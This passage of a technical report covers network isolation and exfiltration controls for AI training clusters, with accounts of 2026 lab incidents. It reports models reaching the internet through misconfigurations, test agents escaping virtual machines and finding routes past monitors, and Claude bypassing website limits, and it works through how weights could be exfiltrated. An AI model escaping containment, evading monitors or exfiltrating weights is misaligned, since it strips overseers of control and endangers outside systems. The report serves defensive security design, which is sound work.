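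Decrypting all traffic on a full 100 Gbit/s link would take fourteen units of the fastest product in the test, at a list cost of about $830,000 over three years. This is a rough guide, because larger devices exist and large buyers negotiate discounts.

### Effects on latency

In the 2018 test, average response time also rose by 672 percent, with increases ranging from 99 to 2,910 percent. The 2025 report instead measured how much traffic each device could carry just before delays began to grow, so the two results can't be compared.

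A percentage can make a small delay look serious. If a proxy raises response time from 2 milliseconds to 15, the increase is 650 percent, but a job that makes 150 requests in a row takes only about two seconds longer. This rarely matters for training jobs. It might matter for an agent that makes thousands of short requests, particularly if the proxy is in another city. At 30 milliseconds of extra delay per request, 10,000 sequential requests take five minutes longer. Placing the proxy beside the cluster avoids most of that delay.

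### Bulk transfers and the Science DMZ

Transfers of large scientific datasets can lose packets behind an inspecting device even if it decrypts nothing. Zurawski, Kissel and colleagues explain in *Improving Data Mobility Through Modern Security Infrastructure* (2025) that many firewalls combine several slower processors to reach their advertised speed. This works for thousands of small connections, but a single fast transfer sends bursts at close to the full speed of the sender's network card, and a firewall with little buffer memory drops some of the packets.

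TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down sharply. For traditional TCP, a common approximation of the resulting speed is

rate ≈ 1.22 × *M* / (*T* × √*p*)

where *M* is the amount of data in a packet, *T* is the round-trip time and *p* is the share of packets lost. With ordinary packets of 1,460 bytes, a 30-millisecond round trip and one packet lost in 10,000, a connection averages about 47 Mbit/s, even on a 100 Gbit/s link. Newer versions of TCP recover faster, and transfer tools open several connections at once, but loss still hurts more over longer distances.

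A Science DMZ avoids the problem by keeping bulk transfers away from the firewall. It is a small, separate part of the network near the site's outside connection. Eli Dart of ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, coined the term in 2009. ESnet's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists three necessary parts: a fast path of capable network devices, dedicated data transfer nodes, and a machine that continuously measures packet loss.

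Zurawski and colleagues tested whether modern firewalls still justify this separation. At a supercomputing conference in Atlanta in November 2024, they sent data from Chicago over a 100 Gbit/s path, first without a firewall and then through each of three firewalls. They ran each test five times, using eight parallel TCP connections for five minutes each time. The table gives the speeds in Gbit/s for IPv4 and IPv6.

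| Packet size and protocol | No firewall | Cisco | Palo Alto | Fortinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 bytes, IPv4 | 87.4 | 12.5 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| 1,500 bytes, IPv6 | 92.4 | No result | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| 9,000 bytes, IPv4 | 98.6 | 65.9 | 98.2 | 75.7 |
| 9,000 bytes, IPv6 | 98.5 | 34.8 | 98.3 | 68.5 |

A configuration problem affected the Cisco device in the tests with 1,500-byte packets, so those results are weak evidence of how the product performs. Results varied most with the larger packets, which are common on research networks but not in offices. One firewall almost matched the direct path, while another lost nearly two-thirds of its speed. Zurawski and colleagues called the results inconclusive because the firewalls mostly ran with default settings, other conference traffic shared the network, and there was no time to find the causes. The tests also used plain TCP traffic, so decryption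 would add to any slowdown.

The results weaken the case for automatically exempting bulk transfers. An organisation can first test its firewall with its own packet sizes, and may find it doesn't need the exemption.

A Science DMZ replaces the firewall with address filters in the routers, an intrusion detection system, and transfer nodes that run only transfer tools. Its rules can be strict because it has so few machines and purposes. Slides from ESnet (2019) suggest, for example, permitting traffic only from partner institutions. This approach works much better for a partner university with fixed addresses than for a public model host on a shared content delivery network.

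Under the exemption, a monitoring system can record that an encrypted transfer went to a permitted partner, but not whether it contained a public dataset or unreleased weights. The exemption also removes the delay that a low cap on transfer volume would impose. At 100 Gbit/s, a file the size of Kimi K3 can be transferred out in about two minutes.

Limiting the node to downloads gives only partial protection, because downloads still require outbound traffic. If acknowledgements take up 2 percent of the download volume, a full-speed download needs 2 Gbit/s outbound, which is enough to send out a file of that size in under two hours. A daily quota on outbound data is stricter, but the safest measure is to prevent the transfer node from reading the weights. According to ESnet, some sites give transfer nodes read-only access to the main file system. This stops the node from changing the files,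 but it can still read and leak them. A node that imports datasets needs access to only one incoming directory.

### When a proxy breaks

A control that blocks all traffic when it breaks "fails closed", and one that lets traffic through "fails open". A forward proxy fails closed if the cluster has no other route out. A device placed in line with the traffic can be set to do either, and some companies choose to fail open so that a fault doesn't cut off the whole office.

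Failing closed is the better choice for a research cluster, because jobs that already have their data can usually continue without the internet. In the 2025 firewall test, NSS Labs failed any device that let forbidden traffic through, under load or for any other reason, and all seven devices passed. An administrator should still test the cluster's own device by stopping its inspection software and cutting its power, because whether it fails closed depends partly on local settings.

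Inspection can also stop without an outage. CyberRatings points out that firewalls don't decrypt traffic by default. If staff replace a faulty device and forget to turn decryption on, every job will still work and no error will reveal the mistake. A scheduled test can catch this by connecting to a host the proxy should decrypt and checking that the private authority issued the certificate.

The effect of a proxy outage on a long training run depends on when the run needs an outside connection. The nodes exchange their calculations over the internal network, so this traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. If the connection drops, the Weights & Biases software keeps trying to send its metrics while training continues. A program that streams its dataset from outside, or regularly contacts an outside licence server, may stop.

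Restarts are the larger risk. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 graphics processors, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At that rate, a six-hour proxy outage would probably overlap with at least one interruption. If restarting the run requires downloading packages or code, the restart would fail, and thousands of processors could sit idle until the proxy returned. Keeping the code, packages, model and recent checkpoints (saved copies of the run's progress) inside the cluster lets the run restart without the proxy.

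A second proxy protects against hardware faults and allows updates without downtime. It doesn't protect against a bad rule that both proxies load at once, so administrators should apply changes to one proxy first and check which requests it refuses. Some updates are urgent. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used by the Envoy proxy among others, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

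### OpenAI's account of cost and delay

In August 2026, OpenAI said that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes. In mid-August, a significant number were still paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard. Safety and alignment work was moved first.

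The statement covers many measures besides network controls, including stronger sandboxes, fewer standing permissions, the removal of shared services, continuous security testing and much wider monitoring of models. OpenAI gave a figure only for monitoring, which it estimated adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference being monitored. It gave no total in money or hours, so nobody outside the company can say what share of the cost came from allow lists. The statement doesn't mention TLS interception.

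Much of the delay also came from changing systems that were already in use. OpenAI had to find out what each workload needed while that workload was stopped. A laboratory could avoid this by recording those needs when it first sets up a workload. The same applies to the later pause in September, when OpenAI suspended its most advanced training after a configuration error gave a model limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, during which the company fixed software flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

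## Combining the layers, and when to disconnect instead

A cluster that runs a volume cap, an allow list and TLS interception needs equipment for all three, and all three take up researchers' time. The table compares what each control does in five cases.

| Case | Volume cap | Domain allow list | TLS interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk theft of weights | Slows it to days or years, which helps if someone is watching | Refuses unlisted destinations | Refuses oversized uploads to listed hosts |
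| Leaked credential | Almost no effect | Refuses unlisted destinations | Blocks exact copies, or keeps the real key at the proxy |
| Upload to a permitted site | Limits only large files | No effect | Restricts the account, path and size |
| Agent acting on outside systems | Almost no effect | Refuses unlisted systems | Limits actions on listed systems, for example to reading |
| Compromised proxy | Still works if a separate device enforces it | Fails if the proxy enforces it | Fails, and exposes decrypted traffic and stored keys |

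The allow list and interception often run on the same proxy. An intruder who takes over that proxy disables both, which leaves small secrets and outside systems practically unprotected.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose the allow list and the inspection rules each have a 5 percent chance of failing at some point in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If both run on one proxy, the chance is

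*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*²

where *c* is the chance that the proxy itself fails and *q* is the chance that either rule fails for some other reason. With *c* at 4 percent and *q* at about 1 percent, *P* is about 4 percent, 16 times higher than for independent layers. However many rules the administrator adds to that proxy, *P* can't fall below *c*. Two rules on the same proxy can catch different mistakes, but they count as one layer against anything that disables the proxy.

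Even for separate devices, 0.25 percent is optimistic against an attacker, who will find a flaw in one device and then look for a flaw in the next.

Separate machines can also fail for the same reason. Two gateways built on Envoy could both have had the Brotli flaw. Two firewalls that load their rules from one file will accept the same mistaken wildcard, and one stolen administrator account may be able to change both. The outer device should therefore run different software, with its own rules and its own administrators.

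The proxy can check names, paths and accounts. A separate gateway outside it checks the proxy's connections against a second copy of the allow list and looks up each address itself. A slow link beyond the gateway limits the total volume of data sent. An intruder who controls the proxy can't reach unlisted hosts or send data quickly, but can still upload small files to any listed host that accepts them.

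An administrator can test the layers by switching them off one at a time on a test network and repeating the same forbidden request. If the request gets out when the proxy's rules are off, the gateway isn't a second layer of protection against it. Testing only the complete system would show that the request was blocked, but not how many layers could block it.

Extra layers also cause extra outages. If traffic must pass through two devices that are each down 0.5 percent of the time, the connection is down for about seven hours a month.

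### Three kinds of internal mirror

Removing a host from the allow list protects against uploads to it even if the proxy fails, but the cluster then needs its own copy of what jobs used to fetch from that host. The training job in the earlier examples uses seven outside hosts, including github.com. Internal copies of packages and models replace five of them, and internal tracking and Git servers replace the other two.

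A cache that fetches on demand downloads a package from the public registry the first time a job requests it, stores a copy and passes it on. Researchers get new releases quickly, and nobody has to maintain a catalogue. However, the job's request triggers an outside connection, which gives the job transitive access. Administrators can give the cache its own allow list and also limit it to a fixed catalogue of package names.

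For a curated copy, staff or an automated scanner chooses the packages and versions, and a separate machine imports them on a schedule, so jobs can't trigger an outside connection. The organisation can also wait a week before importing a new release, since other users often discover malicious packages within days. The wait would also delay security fixes, so those need a faster route. Approving packages one at a time would be slow for a package like rminer, which has 150 dependencies, so the approval tool should handle a package and its dependencies together.

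An offline snapshot is a copy of part of the web as it was on a particular date. Agents can search and read it, but forms, logins and other features that need a live server work only if somebody simulates the server. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of the web, collects more than two billion pages in a typical crawl, so a laboratory has to choose which pages to keep. A snapshot makes experiments easier to repeat, because every run uses the same pages.

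| Mirror | Freshness | Upkeep | Remaining connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand cache | Minutes to hours | Low, apart from security updates | Live, triggered by jobs |
| Curated copy | Hours to weeks | Regular review of packages | Import machine only |
| Offline snapshot | Fixed until the next import | High, especially with simulated sites | None between imports |

Health research has used similar arrangements for years. A trusted research environment is a secure computing system in which approved researchers can analyse patient records but not download them. In the SAIL Databank in Wales, for example, researchers work through a remote desktop, and staff review results before releasing them. Many environments call this review an airlock. Reviewers look for details that could identify a patient, such as a table cell that counts only two or three people.

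The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has published a design in which the packages researchers can install from the mirror depend on how sensitive the data is. At a middle level of sensitivity, they can install any package from the main public Python and R collections through an internal service, but for more sensitive data they can install only approved packages.

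An airlock works well for tables and charts, which a person can check in minutes. Trained models are much harder to check, because they can memorise parts of their training data and a reviewer can't see this by looking at the weights. An AI laboratory should therefore keep checkpoints inside the environment and use a separate, stricter procedure for the few that have to leave.

### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

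After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI rebuilt its research network on the assumption that an attacker might take over any single workload, service or compute node. The company's August technical report on the incident describes several layers of control. OpenAI began restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations and limiting indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. It had relied on private links in 2024, but by August 2026 it was treating them as possible ways out.

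High-risk workloads lost direct and transitive internet access. They can get web content only from a service that supplies cached copies, and only for work that needs it. Other research workloads can use the same service, sometimes with access to live pages, if OpenAI approves each case.

OpenAI also put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If a workload breaks out of its sandbox, the cluster's controls should still block its connections. Other controls aim to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the isolation requirements also cover software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output, such as a program that scores an agent's answers.

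Approved connections still pass through systems that look for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes. OpenAI described these as detection and didn't mention a fixed cap on volume, so they depend on a person or an automatic system responding to the alarm. It was also adding decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them, automated tests of the controls, and a way to halt evaluations across the company. Several of these measures were still in development in August.

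### Training without the live internet

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company now contains its most advanced models during training and evaluation. These models train with no live internet access. They still use browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that they work in an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluations, though some evaluations may still need it.

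The offline world was already in use before the September incident, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). The models weren't fully disconnected, because a misconfigured DNS resolver had left a way out.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training system still isn't completely separate from outside networks, because staff need some connections to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, then used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses. The agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access "in almost every one of these services", according to the company's post, which Business Standard quotes. OpenAI patched the software and informed the vendors.

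OpenAI gave the agents source code and configuration details and let them attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, an advantage many attackers lack. The agents found no internet route they could easily use while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. That is reassuring only if the monitors work and someone stops the run in time. In September, monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time, a connection capped at 10 Mbit/s could carry about 11 GB, roughly 1 percent of a terabyte of weights but more than 5,000 times the 2 MB of source code in the earlier example.

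Monitoring can have flaws of its own. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

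Each connected service adds another chance of failure. If a cluster keeps ten services and each has a 10 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. With three services, it is 27 percent. OpenAI's results suggest that 10 percent may be far too low for a skilled attacker with access to the source code.

Many of these services, including metrics and login checks, can run inside the cluster. If logs have to leave, they can go out through a data diode, which is hardware that carries data in only one direction. The logs still need a fixed format and a volume limit because a workload may control some of their contents.

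OpenAI's agents also escaped from virtual machines and found ways for isolated tasks to communicate through shared hardware. OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machine products and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. A laboratory can also run sensitive tasks on separate physical machines, though this leaves more processors idle.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It has reserved computing power to attack its own defences continuously, and it uses the results in its safety cases, the written arguments for letting a training run or evaluation proceed. The company plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what would qualify. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described sandbox containment as the main protection for models during research.

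### Anthropic's restriction

Anthropic restricted its models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

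Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Some coverage says the restriction applies only to Anthropic's newer models, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reports that it covers internal evaluations in general.

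Anthropic built new tools to detect and block unsafe web activity. In testing, they blocked all the reported cases, but this is limited evidence because Anthropic already knew about those cases. The company also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which cites TechCrunch.

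A laboratory's own network controls don't cover evaluations that other organisations run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the incidents the company disclosed in July arose from a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. A laboratory that sends a model to an outside evaluator should therefore require the same isolation tests there before the evaluation starts.

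### The cost of disconnecting and the case for it

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted the security benefits would justify this burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said another difficulty is that training needs many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem.

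Adler's objection is strongest against an air gap around a whole data centre. OpenAI instead cut off the models' access and kept the connections that staff need to run experiments. This avoids most of the relocation cost, but leaves in place the connected services in which its agents found flaws. The engineer's objection applies to both approaches, since somebody has to find and replace every outside resource a training environment uses. OpenAI has acknowledged that its wider security changes were costly and slowed research.

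A company that disconnects alone may fall behind competitors that stay connected. But it still gets some of the benefits, whatever its competitors do. Its agents are less able to damage other people's systems, and its weights are harder to steal.

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard calls for disconnecting the network around model weights. The main reason to do so is the capability of the attackers the standard has to stop. RAND's fifth security level covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which may know of a flaw in a proxy or firewall that its vendor hasn't found. If the network has no outside connection, an attacker on the internet can't use that flaw. Insiders and physical media remain a risk, so the draft combines disconnection with other controls, including its bandwidth limit.

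Disconnection is most practical when staff can copy a job's inputs in advance and the useful output is small, as in training on a fixed dataset. A narrow allow list is usually better for a job that has to test software against a live commercial service, provided the job has no access to weights and its actions can't do much harm.

### A design with three tiers

Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers sorts its workloads by whether they can read unreleased weights and whether they run code that nobody there has reviewed.

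Ordinary research jobs keep a filtered connection through a forward proxy with a short allow list, and get packages and models from a curated mirror. The proxy decrypts traffic only to hosts that accept uploads, and a separate gateway enforces a daily quota for each project. Every night, a test job tries to contact an unlisted host, connect to a server with a faulty certificate and upload a file to an outside account. All three attempts should fail, and a permitted download should succeed. The main upkeep work is reviewing new hosts and keeping certificates working in the laboratory's software images.

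Jobs with access to weights have no route to the internet and instead use a curated mirror and internal tracking and Git servers. Results leave through an airlock, where a second person approves each release and a separate device limits the total volume. Under RAND's example limit of 1 percent of the weights' size a year, a 1.4 TB model would allow 14 GB a year, or about 38 MB a day for the whole group, which is enough for charts and short summaries. A link fixed at this average speed would take 38 minutes to send a 1 MB chart, so the laboratory may prefer a faster link with a daily quota, although the quota then depends on software. To test the limit, staff turn off the approval step on a test network and try to send more than a day's allowance of random data. The transfer should stop, and an alarm should reach a person. The main drawback for researchers is waiting for results.

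Agents that run untrusted code work in virtual machines with an offline snapshot of the web and no internet access. The sandbox and the cluster each block internet access, and they have different administrators. Tasks don't share any service they can write to, and they hold no credentials that work outside. If the laboratory is training the agent's model, it keeps the weights on separate machines that never run the agent's code. Only the model's text and the results of its actions pass between those machines and the virtual machines.

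Before a major run, the laboratory runs attacking agents against an isolated copy of this environment, with its source code and configuration. It also disables each network layer in turn and triggers a harmless alarm to measure how long the automatic stop takes. The tests need computing power, and researchers lose access to live sites and must wait for additions to the snapshot. OpenAI has also reserved its strictest controls for the workloads it considers most dangerous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that these controls apply to cyber-related work and to Astra, a model family that OpenAI thought might reach a critical level of cyber capability.

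The earlier formula for time lost to approvals gives a rough comparison. The numbers are invented and leave out equipment, reviewers' time and idle processors.

| Workloads | Researchers | Requests per researcher per month | Time to write each | Wait in working hours | Share of work blocked | Hours lost per researcher per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 70 | 1 new host | 30 minutes | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
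| Access to weights | 20 | 10 releases of results | 6 minutes | 4 | 10% | 5 |
| Untrusted code | 10 | 2 additions to the snapshot | 30 minutes | 24 | 25% | 13 |

In total, the laboratory loses about 280 hours a month. Putting all 100 researchers under the rules for untrusted code would raise the loss to 1,300 hours, an increase of more than the working time of six full-time researchers. Since the stricter tiers are slower, people will be tempted to label their jobs as ordinary. The scheduler should assign the tier itself, based on the files a job can read and whether it runs an agent, and reject any job it can't classify.
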